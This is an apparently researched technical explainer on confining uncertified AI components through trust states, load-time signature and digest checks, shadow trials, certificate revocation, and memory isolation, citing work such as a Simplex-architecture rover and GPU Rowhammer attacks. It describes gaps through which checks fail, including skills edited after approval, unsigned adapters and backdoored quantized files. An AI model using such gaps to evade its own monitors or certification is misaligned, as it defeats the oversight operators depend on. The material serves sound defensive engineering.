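# Running unverified AI components under restriction and falling back when their certification is withdrawn

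## What is being restricted, and what certification can establish

Some computer systems run AI components before they are certified, or keep running them after their certification is withdrawn. A component is any separately loadable part, such as a model, a learned controller, an agent or an agent's plug-in. Certification is a recorded decision that a named version of a component meets stated requirements under stated conditions. Without it, the system gives a component less memory, less processor time and fewer permissions than it gives trusted programs. The system also keeps a conservative path, which is a simpler and better verified way of doing the job, for when it cannot rely on the component.

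Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used this arrangement on a small rover that drove itself along the corridors of their laboratory. A neural network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons takes three distances from a laser scanner, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to either side, and outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. A second controller follows a few fixed rules. It caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second when a wall or obstacle comes within an outer zone, and at 1 metre per second in a nearer zone. In the nearest zone, it stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop. Both programs run on one circuit board, which a hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, splits into two virtual machines with separate processor cores, memory regions and ports. The safe machine runs the rule-based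 controller and has access to the laser scanner and the motors. The other machine runs the network and has access to the camera and the internet connection. The network can reach the motors only through a shared buffer, from which the safe machine reads its commands.

Nesti and colleagues issue no certificate, and their monitor uses only distances. Suppose the operator held a certificate for this version of the network, in these corridors, at up to 1 metre per second, and then withdrew it. The network's weights would be the same as the day before, and its commands might look just as sensible. The safe machine would still stop passing those commands to the motors and halt the rover, which is about all its own rules can do without a network to steer. The hypervisor could take back the cores and memory, and the network would also lose the camera feed and internet connection. In the published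 design, a clear stretch of corridor is enough reason to lift the speed caps, but after the withdrawal it would no longer be a reason to let the network drive.

### Trust states

The runtime, the software that loads and starts components, needs to record each component's status, called its trust state, as one of four values.

| Trust state | Meaning | What the component may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nobody has established how it behaves | Run within tight limits; cause effects only through a check that does not depend on the component, such as a person's approval |
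| Shadow | It is on trial with live inputs | Read those inputs; its outputs go to a log and have no effect |
| Verified | A certificate in force covers this version and these conditions | Cause the effects that the certificate lists |
| Revoked | Someone has withdrawn the certificate or barred the version | Cause no effects and hold no credentials; run, if at all, for diagnosis |

A shadow component may read more live data than an unverified one but can do less with it, so permissions do not increase steadily as a component moves toward "verified".

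Every component starts as unverified, whoever supplied it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) applies this rule to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend a language-model agent. A skill without a verification level counts as unverified, and each irreversible act it leads to, such as sending an email or deleting a remote file, requires approval. The operator may move a component from unverified to shadow once it has passed a check at load time. Only a certifier may then move it to verified, and the certifier's authority to vouch for that kind of component must already be on record. Metere's loader rejects a skill that claims a higher level than its signer has authority to attest, and the runtime never raises a level during a session. Promotion to verified can take considerable work. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) sets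 out automated checks of a module's dependencies and build, then a security review by human auditors, then sandbox trials, all before release. The component has no part in these decisions at any stage, because an agent that could edit its own skill might pass inspection and then rewrite the inspected text.

Withdrawal calls for the opposite rule, under which the certifier, the operator or an automatic monitor can each revoke a certificate, and a timer revokes it on expiry. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), a proposal for licensing high-risk AI, would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation. The rules differ because a mistaken grant puts an unexamined program in charge, while a mistaken withdrawal leaves the system on its conservative path for a while. That does little harm to a rover in a corridor, but it does more where the conservative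 path is poor or dangerous to stay on for long. Anyone who can forge a revocation can also switch the service off, so the runtime has to check who sent the order. A component can enter the revoked state without ever having held a certificate, for instance when someone steals the key that signed it. A revoked component cannot return directly to verified. It re-enters as unverified, and the certifier looks at new evidence.

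Some designs replace fixed labels with a score or base the labels on one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) maps a numerical trust score, which can decay over time, onto four levels from "unsigned" to "formally verified". Metere objects that a sliding score would let an agent argue its way up gradually. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) tests a related question with 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent proposes to write a file. A weighted risk score, at its published example settings, let through 56 of the 63 injected failures that should have been blocked. After tuning in hindsight, the same score gave the same result in every case as a rule requiring every mandatory check to pass, so the problem was mostly the settings. But the all-must-pass rule itself let through 35 of 79 injected failures in a fresh set that another vendor's model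 had written blind, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on labels. Neither a decision rule nor a certificate can account for a fault that none of its checks detects.

### Authentic, loaded as expected, and well behaved

People who call a component "verified" may mean one of three things. The first is authentication, which checks the component's identity, usually with a digital signature or a digest (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). The second is attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware or a trusted program about which software the machine loaded. The third is that the component's behaviour meets a requirement, which only certification addresses.

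Authentication has well-established rules. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) adopts a control from NIST, the US standards institute, that requires software to be cryptographically authenticated before installation, and applies it to all code on AI accelerators inside the enclaves for model weights. The same standard warns that an attacker might leak data by chaining small approved operations. The sequence causes the harm, even though every operation in it is authentic.

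A valid signature also doesn't show that the machine loaded the file the operator expected. In a trial in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), the evidence had a valid signature, but the digest recorded for the model differed from the reference value. The verifier returned "contested", whereas a check of the signature alone would have passed. The trial used a stand-in digest and no real model file, so it tests the comparison but provides little evidence about measuring a large model in practice. For a hosted agent, the comparison has to cover more than the model. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the code of the agent's tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions before the agent runs, though only in simulation and only once, when a request first enters. The measurement doesn't cover anything loaded afterwards. In *Proof-of-Guardrail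 in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the hardware measures the guardrail program at the start and the developer's agent loads later, so a verifier can conclude a good deal about the guardrail but much less about the agent.

Nesti and colleagues' second test rig includes a component that would pass authentication and attestation and still fail its requirement. In the rig, a network of 769 parameters controls a motor to keep a pendulum balanced upright. The network was trained in simulation with small random pushes. When the real pendulum took a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched control of the motor to a simple proportional controller, which recovered it. The network's file had not changed, so its signature would have verified and its digest would have matched.

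The same gap exists in hosted services, where no visible failure reveals it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for a language model that helps score grant applications. Attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rubric processed the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair. Bicakci cites earlier work in which such scores varied with a proposal's framing and length, and a model with that bias would still pass attestation every time.

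Certification depends on authentication and attestation all the same. A finding about one version is worthless if the machine has loaded another.

### How a certificate can end while the program runs unchanged

A testable certificate establishes only a narrow claim. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) ask a public authority to first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the domain of inputs, ε, over which it must hold. The test then varies inputs at random within that domain, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to those figures to estimate how often that confidence would be high enough to count as a failure. The network passes if the resulting bound is below δ. The result applies only within ε, and it does not cover deliberate attacks, because the method treats failures as random events. It also depends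 on a normal distribution, which Levy and Perl concede does not fit every kind of input. A later test against the same δ and ε can invalidate the certificate.

A certificate can stop being valid in several ways, most obviously when the component is updated. The update produces a different file, to which the old evidence may barely apply. Some deployed systems ignore this. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), a user's approval of an agent skill attaches to the skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its content, so an author or attacker can edit the instructions after installation without needing new approval. Zabolotnii's policy ties each approval to the versions of the component, the context, the rules, the input and the output, and the approval lapses if any of them changes before the agent acts.

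A program's environment can change even when the program does not. Nesti and colleagues set the rover's speed caps by experiment because its wheels slip on the smooth corridor floor. Those experiments would not support using the same caps on gravel or a ramp. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The network's weights did not change, but the rover began to weave, probably because training had not included such high speeds, and it came close enough to the walls to trigger the speed caps. It still reached the end of the course without a safety stop. A certificate for speeds up to 1 metre per second would not have covered any of that run.

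New evidence can invalidate a certificate even when neither the program nor its surroundings have changed. Saparning lists four grounds for revocation: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds from a regulator. All but the third can arise without changing a byte on the machine, so comparing digests will not detect them. The running system therefore needs a separate channel for revocation notices.

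### Three restrictions and the harms they address

Without limits on which memory it can read and write, a faulty or hostile component could overwrite the data of the program meant to check it, or read keys and private records. Designers therefore want spatial isolation, which means that one component cannot read or change another's memory or devices. Rushby (1999) explains in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* that older aircraft had much of this isolation because the autopilot, autothrottle and flight management each had their own computer, so faults stayed largely inside the computer where they arose. When these functions share a machine, the designer has to provide the isolation through hardware and software.

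Limits on processor time address delay. A component that never touches another's memory can still monopolize a core or saturate the memory bus until a braking command comes too late. Temporal isolation means that one component cannot delay another beyond a stated bound. On the pendulum rig, the network's virtual machine has three virtual processors and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the safe machine has one virtual processor and 256 megabytes. The safe machine's control task runs every 4 milliseconds. Over 10,000 samples, a full exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest reply arrived about 24 microseconds before the deadline. These measurements do not prove a bound, but the design can tolerate the lack of proof because the monitor also checks for fresh commands from the network and can switch to the simple controller if they stop arriving on time.

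A sandbox is an execution environment that limits a component's effects on the outside world by restricting which files, network connections, devices and tools it can reach. The rover's network can reach the internet but has no direct connection to the motors. For agent skills, Metere proposes a fixed vocabulary of capabilities, such as contacting a named host, starting a process, posting to a public channel and making a payment. The runtime refuses any capability that the skill did not declare.

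None of these restrictions makes the component's output correct. A network that stays within its own memory, answers on time and runs in a flawless sandbox can still command full speed towards a wall. On the rover, a separate distance check prevents the collision. Similarly, an agent with permission to send one email can still send the wrong email.

All three also depend on components that must be trusted. NIST's glossary uses *trusted computing base (TCB)* for the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy, which here means everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. On the rover, it includes at least the hypervisor, the processor features it uses, the configuration that assigns each port, and the safe machine. A bug in the hypervisor could break the isolation of every partition at once. For cloud infrastructure, He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign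 Assurance Boundary*, include an admission gate, a policy engine, an evidence record, a revocation controller, the signing keys and the broker that carries out approved actions. They exclude the evidence collector, and acknowledge that a compromised source could sign false evidence and have it accepted.

No published system appears to combine all three restrictions with the withdrawal of a certificate. The rover comes closest on restriction, but physical danger triggers its fallback, as is usual in runtime assurance, which pairs an unverified controller with a verified backup. Both *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describe a switch that acts when the monitored state approaches a violation of the safety conditions. He and Yu come closest on withdrawal. Their broker refuses an action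 if its certificate has expired, if a revocation has come into force since the certificate was issued, or if the state of the infrastructure has drifted too far from the evidence. But their certificates cover an agent's individual actions, and the mechanism governs changes to infrastructure, not the agent's memory or processor time. Building the full pattern therefore means combining parts from real-time systems, operating systems, access control and runtime assurance. Whoever builds it has to check that the parts' assumptions are compatible, because a partition that contains accidental faults may not hold against an agent that an attacker controls.

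## Checking a component at load time and running it in shadow

The best time for a runtime to restrict a component is before it first runs, when its files have touched no live data and no other program. The load-time check identifies the files and who has vouched for them, and the runtime uses the result to set the component's trust state and permissions. The check cannot establish how often the component will be wrong, so the operator also needs a trial. Running the component in shadow on live inputs is a way to do this at little risk.

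### The load-time check

The check has six steps.

1. The runtime computes a digest of everything that determines the component's behaviour. That means the weights, the code around them and the configuration, which for an agent includes the system prompt and the list of tools. A large model is a directory of files, so the runtime hashes each file and then hashes the list of results.
2. It verifies the signature over that list, using a key from the operator's own record of trusted signers. If the signature fails, the load stops.
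3. It looks up the certificate for this digest and compares the certificate's conditions with the installation at hand. The certificate imagined earlier for the rover's network would name the laboratory corridors and a speed of up to 1 metre per second.
4. It asks whether anyone has revoked the certificate, the version or the signer's key. The answer is only as good as the revocation list behind it, which may be out of date.
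5. It assigns one of the four trust states from these results. If the revocation service does not answer, the cautious choice is unverified.
6. It derives permissions from the trust state. A verified component gets a permission only if the component requested it, the certificate covers it and the operator allows it on this machine.

The signature in step 2 does little more than tie the files to a signer. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, bundles the signature with either a public key or a chain of certificates that identifies the signer. Checking signatures would not have protected SolarWinds customers, because attackers put malicious code into updates that carried the company's trusted signature. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* reports that roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded those updates. A provenance record under the SLSA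 framework goes further than a signature by identifying who built a file, with what instructions and from which dependencies. An operator can use it to notice a file that came from the wrong place or the wrong sources, although a compromised build system could also issue a false record.

Step 3 works only for conditions that don't change after loading, such as the site, the processor or a configured speed cap. Weather and floor surface can change, so Levy and Perl leave them to a monitor that triggers a minimum-risk manoeuvre when conditions fall outside the certified domain.

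Metere's loader for agent skills is a fairly complete example of the check. It parses the skill's manifest and rejects unknown fields, finds the signer among the trusted keys, and verifies the signature. It then compares the skill's classification label with the clearances of the signer and the operator, and its claimed verification level with the signer's authority. Finally, it registers the skill's declared capabilities. Any failure aborts the load. The loader also rejects an old signed manifest once it has seen a newer one, so an attacker cannot bring back a version with a known flaw. But none of its seven steps checks a revocation list, and Metere leaves open how to evict a skill mid-session after the operator stops trusting its signer.

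### When the checked bytes are not the loaded bytes

All six steps are wasted if the machine then runs something else, which can easily happen with hosted models. On Kubernetes, software that schedules programs across a cluster of machines, an admission controller can inspect a program's specification and refuse to start it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) points out that when a model is kept as loose files in cloud storage, the specification holds only their address. The files arrive after every admission decision, so whoever controls the storage can replace them without the controller detecting the change.

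Kliukovkin proposes moving the check into the program that downloads the files, the only part of the serving platform that handles every byte. The operator writes the expected digest into the specification, and the downloader rejects anything that doesn't match. The added time is a fair concern, because a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes and took 40.7 minutes to fetch from storage in his tests. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. The design is still a proposal to the developers of KServe, the platform he worked on.

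Some of the gap remains even then, because the downloader checks the files only once and leaves them on a volume that other programs in the same group can reach. One of those programs could alter the files before the model server reads them. If only the server crashes and restarts, it reads the files again without a new check. A stricter design would copy the files into memory that no other program can write to, hash that copy, and run it.

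Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized file instead of the weights that the developer signed. The file stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four, and usually comes from a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None of them recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment.

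For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, however, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler floating-point setting and, for some models, the quantization recipe for each part of the network. They then reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors and five of eight on Arm. They also tried to separate ordinary rounding differences from tampering with a statistical test, which caught evenly spread changes above a certain size but missed a targeted edit. A verifier therefore needs an exact match. A signature from the converter is no substitute, because a dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file.

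An operator whose certificate rests on testing can take a simpler route: test the quantized file itself and put that file's digest on the certificate. It then matters much less whether the file was faithfully derived from the signed weights, though tampering during the conversion could still add a backdoor that ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger.

The files around the weights also need to be signed and verified. Operators often sign only the weights, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that templates and configuration files then go unchecked unless the whole bundle is signed and verified. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a model, can change the model's behaviour a great deal while the signature on the original weights stays valid. Each round of fine-tuning, quantization or adaptation calls for a new measurement and a new signature,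 according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), but the new signature does not renew the certificate.

Prompts and tool lists are harder to check because an agent may fetch tool descriptions from a server after the runtime has computed the digest. The operator can store approved copies in the signed bundle and refuse any others. If the operator wants to accept changes, the runtime should repeat the six steps whenever the list changes and treat the agent as unverified until it has finished them.

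### What four kinds of certificate claim

The value of the certificate lookup in step 3 depends on what the certificate attests to. Four recent proposals differ widely on this, and none certifies that a component is usually right.

*Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) certifies that a program has no direct means of causing an effect. The program compiles to WebAssembly, a bytecode format in which a module can call only the outside functions that it lists as imports. McCann permits only whitelisted imports, which handle data or describe an intended action. To make a web request, the program returns a description of the request, and a separate interpreter checks it against policy before acting on it. The system previously scanned a program's imports for networking modules, but a programmer could defeat that scan by joining two strings into the name of a networking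 library while the program ran.

A purity certificate holds a digest of the program, a digest of its classified import list, and a signature over both. At load time, a gate verifies the signature and the two digests. It then reads the imports from the program itself, compares them with the list, looks each one up in the current whitelist, and confirms the "pure" verdict. This repeated check is the scheme's best feature. McCann warns that someone who stole the certifier's key could pass off any program as pure, but a gate that follows the published steps should still reject a program whose imports are not on the whitelist.

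McCann proves, without a proof assistant, that a program accepted by the gate satisfies the purity condition. The proof assumes that five trusted parts work correctly: the WebAssembly runtime, the permitted host functions, the whitelist, the gate and the interpreter. McCann also measures speed on a handful of programs. A check takes 39–42 microseconds according to the paper's abstract, and 49–53 according to its detailed results for the two production programs timed. Either is negligible compared with a call to a language model. A pure program can still loop forever, or hide a secret in the address of a web request that it describes. The gate also stores the digests it has accepted, and McCann specifies no way to revoke a single certificate. To revoke one, an operator has to raise the minimum whitelist version, which may invalidate others as well.

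Metere's levels for skills depend on people and tests. At the "declared" level, a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its side effects stay within its declared capabilities. A "tested" skill has also passed an adversarial trial. A "formal" skill would come with a machine-checkable proof, which Metere calls aspirational. The operator fixes the levels for the whole session before the runtime reads any model output, web page or message, so an attacker's text cannot influence them. Skills at higher levels are interrupted less often. The runtime itself approves and logs a declared skill's irreversible acts if they fall within its declared capabilities, while an unverified skill would have to wait for a person to approve them.

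The adversarial trial compares the runtime's log with the actual changes to a set of files. Metere, whose company develops the underlying framework, ran it 27,000 times with scripted agents. It flagged every injected fault, such as a write that bypassed the gate, and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that the comparison works, but almost no evidence that the levels do. In the clean runs, the gate approved every destructive request, and the runs passed because the log recorded each one. A skill would also pass if it deleted the wrong file with approval or, as Metere acknowledges, wrote false figures into the right file.

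*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes behaviour certificates, which are permission lists. A developer declares which tools, files and commands an agent may use, the developer or the operator signs the declaration, and code around the agent checks each call against it. For example, a malicious message could not make an email assistant send anything if the certificate allowed only read access. Such a certificate limits an agent's authority but contains no finding about its behaviour. The paper gives no proof or measurements, and Neelou and colleagues concede that a badly written certificate can create a false sense of security.

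Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contracts check whether a component is eligible for each task, rather than checking it at load time. An eligibility function takes the component, the task, the context, the current evidence and the policy version, and returns 1 if the component may do the task now and 0 otherwise. The runtime evaluates it before each step that invokes a component, and again after a retry, a switch of component or a change of policy. An agent eligible to summarise a patient's notes might therefore be ineligible to draft a prescription from them. The runtime also makes other mandatory checks, such as whether the information is fresh, and treats an unknown result as a failure.

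Zabolotnii proves one proposition, that a weighted risk score based on yes-or-no signals is equivalent to requiring every check to pass only if the score's threshold is no higher than its smallest weight, so that any one warning blocks an action. To test whether tracking versions and approvals helps, he wrote 18 short scenarios and their intended answers. The full contract got all 18 right, a variant that looked only at the present state got 12, and one that let old verifications and approvals survive a change of context or policy got 13. Because he wrote both the scenarios and the answers, this is a consistency check. In a later set of 72 simulated attempts to merge code, the contract did exactly as well as a separately written baseline with the same rules.

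| Scheme | What it asserts | When the runtime decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill verification levels | A signer has examined or tested the skill's side effects | Once, before the session reads outside input | Scripted runs of the audit comparison; the levels remain a proposal |
| Purity certificates | The program has no direct means of causing effects | At load, then from a cache | Proofs on paper; timings on a few programs |
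| Behaviour certificates | The agent may use the listed tools, files and commands | At each call | Proposal only |
| Runtime Assurance Contracts | This component may do this task now | Before each step | One proposition; synthetic cases |

Metere's frozen levels and Zabolotnii's repeated decisions seem to conflict. Freezing prevents an agent from gaining a higher level through what it says, but it makes the runtime slow to react when something changes. Repeated evaluation reacts quickly but gives an attacker more decisions to influence. A runtime can get most of both benefits if the load-time check sets a ceiling and later checks can only lower it.

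### How shadow execution works

A certificate that states a failure rate, as Levy and Perl describe, requires evidence of how the component performs on real inputs. Shadow execution, which carmakers often call shadow mode and hospitals call a silent trial, provides some of that evidence.

The runtime sends each live input to both the component on trial and the live controller, which may be the conservative path, an older model or a person. It blocks every effect the component attempts and records the component's output with the time and version. Afterwards, the operator compares that output with what the live controller did and, where possible, with what turned out to be correct. The rover's fixed rules cannot steer, so a person or an older network would have to drive during the trial.

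There would be little reason to install a component that always agreed with the live controller, so somebody has to examine the disagreements and judge which side was right. In medicine, a later diagnosis may settle the question, but there may be no way to tell for a steering command that nobody carried out.

Blocking a shadow component's effects is also difficult, because disconnecting the motors or turning off permission to send email stops only the obvious ones. If the component shares a cache with the live system, its entries can change the answers that live users get. If it takes messages from a shared queue, the live system may never receive them. Even reading outside data can have effects. A call to a paid service costs money and uses up a quota that the live system also needs, and the address in a web request can carry private data to whoever runs the server. The trial log also holds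 a copy of that private data.

A shadow model that shares an accelerator with the live system competes with it for memory and processing time, and can make it respond late. This effect is easy to overlook because it involves no forbidden operation. The trial may then record the live controller performing badly and make the shadow model look better than it is. A shadow model can also affect outcomes through people who see its output. If a doctor can see its prediction, the prediction may influence the treatment, and the later diagnosis is no longer an independent check.

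Programs that only describe their effects are well suited to shadow trials. McCann separated the program from the interpreter for another purpose, but in a shadow trial the runtime could log the list of intended actions without passing it to the interpreter. Metere's runtime holds reversible file changes in a memory buffer until it commits them or rolls them back, and a shadow trial could always roll them back. Neither technique reduces the load a shadow trial puts on the hardware.

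Agents are also difficult to test in shadow because they usually need the result of one action before they can choose the next. If the runtime blocks a database update and returns nothing, the trial ends at the first blocked action. Recorded replies from the live system work only while the agent makes the same calls as that system. Once its calls differ, the operator needs a simulator. Zabolotnii's merge study used scripted test results and reviewer responses for this purpose. The trial's results then partly reflect the behavior of the simulator as well as the agent.

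### What a clean trial supports

Suppose a component fails each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* = 30,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 10,000. A component with a higher failure rate would complete all 30,000 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. One failure in the 30,000 trials raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 6,300.

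The same calculation shows that stricter targets quickly become impractical to test. Levy and Perl discuss certifying an emergency braking system to a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. They note that Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, gives the required sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it. If the error margin has to be as small as the failure probability itself, the required size is more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take over 70,000 years at a million samples per second. The zero-failure formula requires about 4.6 billion clean trials for the same claim, which might be feasible in simulation but hardly on the road.

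Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The pendulum rig runs one cycle every 4 milliseconds, so it completes 30,000 cycles in two minutes, but nobody should certify a controller on two minutes of balancing. The state barely changes between successive cycles, so if the network handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next. If failures cluster by run, 30,000 decisions from 100 separate runs count as closer to 100 independent trials, and the bound is then about 3%. A failure rate per cycle can also sound low because the cycles are so short. On that rig, one failure in 10,000 cycles would mean one every 40 seconds on average.

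The formula also assumes that the operator notices every failure. If the comparison catches only three quarters of them, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 4/*n*. In Zabolotnii's blind-written test set, his detectors missed 16 of 62 injected faults, even after he excluded the cases they were never meant to catch and two that his test rig had mishandled. The missed faults included passwords split across several lines and settings that silently switched off a test suite. Because the cases were constructed, they do not give a miss rate for ordinary use, but such faults would leave a shadow log looking clean.

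Repeated attempts weaken the result as well. A developer who fixes the component after each failure and restarts the trial is testing a series of versions. If twenty versions all have a failure rate at the limit, one can be expected to pass by luck. The operator should therefore record the failed trials along with the successful one, and require a longer clean run after many attempts.

### Why the bound does not carry over to live control

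During a shadow trial, the live controller determines which states the component receives as input. A proportional controller keeps the pendulum close to upright, so a network in shadow receives mostly near-upright states and may match the controller on all of them. Once the network controls the pendulum, a slightly wrong command tilts it, and the next input is a state that the trial seldom or never included. In the earlier experiment, a strong push sent the network towards instability, which shows that it can fail in such states.

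A rough calculation shows how much a component's errors can multiply when its actions affect its later inputs. Call a step bad if the component's command differs from the live controller's, and suppose the trial has shown that the chance of a bad step is at most *p*. Until its first bad step, the component would follow the same path as the live controller, so the bound applies. After that, the system may enter states the trial didn't cover, where the bound may not hold, and in the worst case every remaining step is bad. The expected number of bad steps over *T* steps can then reach *pT*(*T* + 1)/2, compared with only *pT* if the component's actions didn't affect its inputs. With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *T* at 100, that is about 0.5 bad steps instead of 0.01.

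Most systems will do better than the worst case because feedback corrects many small errors. A monitor also limits the damage if it detects when the system leaves familiar states and returns it to them within a few steps, although a component that can keep proposing actions has repeated chances to propose one the monitor wrongly accepts. A shadow trial tests neither the feedback nor the monitor's ability to return the system to familiar states, because the component's actions are never carried out.

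The bound carries over better when a component's outputs have little influence on its later inputs. For example, a model's reading of one patient's X-ray does not affect which patient comes next. A model that scores grant applications is similar at first, but applicants may learn what scores well and write accordingly, and the trial inputs then stop being representative. An agent working through a long task is closer to the pendulum, because each of its actions changes what it reads next.

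### Promotion to verified

The certifier needs some evidence from live control before granting a broad certificate to a component that will act on its surroundings. The certifier can start with narrow conditions under which the conservative path can recover from a mistake. The rover's network might first drive at half a metre per second in an empty corridor, with the distance check active. If those runs go well, the certifier can issue a new certificate that allows a higher speed. Each certificate should record the number of independent runs, the failures, the conditions and the resulting bound, so that later readers can see what evidence supports the label "verified".

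The digest on the certificate must also match the component that will run. The match can fail at promotion, because a trial configuration often contains simulated tools or disabled outputs, and switching to real ones changes the files that the digest covers. Putting the blocking mechanism outside the component is safer, because the operator can then remove it without altering those files.

An updated component has to repeat this whole process. Levy and Perl's method needs no access to the model's internals, so much of the repeat testing can run automatically, but the new version starts with no clean trials. If the developer releases a new model every week and the certificate requires 30,000 independent trials, the service has to produce more than 4,000 of them a day or the component will never leave the shadow state.

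## Separating memory on processors and accelerators

A component may spend weeks in the unverified or shadow state, usually on the same machine as the programs that check it. Spatial isolation keeps it out of their memory. On a processor, this isolation depends on address translation. Programs use virtual addresses, and the hardware determines which physical memory, if any, each read or write reaches. Accelerators such as graphics processors (GPUs) reach memory by another route, so they need a separate check.

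### One memory access and three checks

Suppose the component runs as a process inside its own virtual machine and tries to read the hexadecimal address 5A123. Hardware translates addresses in blocks of memory called pages, which are commonly 4 kilobytes each. The first two digits, 5A, are the page number, and the last three, 123, give the position within that page.

The processor first looks up page 5A in the page table that the guest operating system keeps for this process. The entry gives a new page number, say 21, and records whether the process may read, write or execute that page. If the entry is missing or does not permit reading, the processor stops the access and hands control to the operating system.

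A component that has taken over its operating system can rewrite that table, so the processor translates the result, 21123, again using a second table that the hypervisor keeps for the whole virtual machine. The processor looks up 21 there, finds 9F, and reads physical address 9F123. The guest operating system cannot edit the second table, so even a fully compromised guest can reach only the memory the hypervisor has assigned to it.

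Both lookups happen inside the processor, and a device can bypass them. Network cards, disks and GPUs copy data to and from main memory on their own, a technique called direct memory access. If the guest controls a network card, the guest's driver can tell the card to send the data at physical address 33000. Even if that page belongs to the machine that runs the safe controller and neither of the guest's tables leads to it, the card can read it because it doesn't use those tables. The driver could also overwrite the page by telling the card to store an incoming packet there.

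The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) blocks this route. It sits between the devices and main memory and checks each device's requests against another table, which the hypervisor controls. If that table doesn't give the card access to page 33, the copy fails.

Operators can't assume that this check is on, because BIOS settings leave the IOMMU off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The article covers two attacks that need the IOMMU to be off. Both use Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells changes bits in the next row. A program on the GPU changes bits this way until the GPU can read and write all of the processor's memory.

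Turning on the IOMMU helps a great deal but doesn't stop every attack. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over a machine with the IOMMU running. They started with an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and used Rowhammer to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which gave the program access to all of the GPU's memory. The IOMMU still confined the GPU to permitted parts of main memory, but those included the GPU driver's own buffers. The driver trusted the data in these buffers, and corrupting it triggered bugs that gave the attackers full control of the operating system. The IOMMU worked as designed, but it only controls where a device may write and doesn't check what it writes. Lin and colleagues suggest that drivers copy data from the GPU into a staging buffer and check it before use.

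Lin and colleagues assumed in their experiment that the GPU's error-correcting memory was off. They found two cloud providers that rent out such GPUs with it off by default, probably because error correction can reduce speed by up to 10% and memory by 6%. Turning it on may not be enough, since *GPUThor* (2026) extends Rowhammer to GPUs with error correction on. NVIDIA told Lin and colleagues that it might update its security notice.

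Some devices also take over part of the IOMMU's work. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2027) describes how a device requests a translation from the IOMMU once, caches it, and then sends physical addresses straight to memory. This is faster, but the host now relies on the device to use only the translations it received, which in effect makes the device part of the trusted computing base.

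### Processes and partitioning hypervisors

The simplest arrangement runs the component as an ordinary process on the same operating system as everything else. A process should be able to access another's memory only through deliberate sharing or special privileges. The trusted computing base is very large because it includes the whole kernel and every driver loaded into it, and any of that code can edit any page table. No proof covers a general-purpose kernel such as Linux. *GPUBreach* shows how bugs in a single driver can undo the separation.

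A partitioning hypervisor needs less trusted code because it does less: it assigns fixed cores, memory and devices to each partition and allows communication only through channels that the configuration defines. The trusted computing base consists of the hypervisor, its configuration, the hardware and the software that starts the hypervisor. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) lists the memory requirements for such a hypervisor. The hypervisor must control access to the partitions' memory, to its own records and to devices, and it must give each partition a fixed quota so that none can use up the rest. The paper treats fault isolation as a separate property, which means that a failure in one partition does not cause a failure in another.

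Standards differ in what they require for isolation. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires that one component not "contaminate" another's code or data, and its rule on memory covers "at a minimum, write access". A partition could meet that rule even if its neighbour could read all its memory. Cesarano and colleagues point out that a product which controls writes will in practice control reads too, but an operator whose neighbouring partition holds keys or patient records should ask for evidence that it does. On timing, safety requires only that one partition's use of the hardware does not delay another, while security requires that a partition be unable even to detect whether another is using the hardware.

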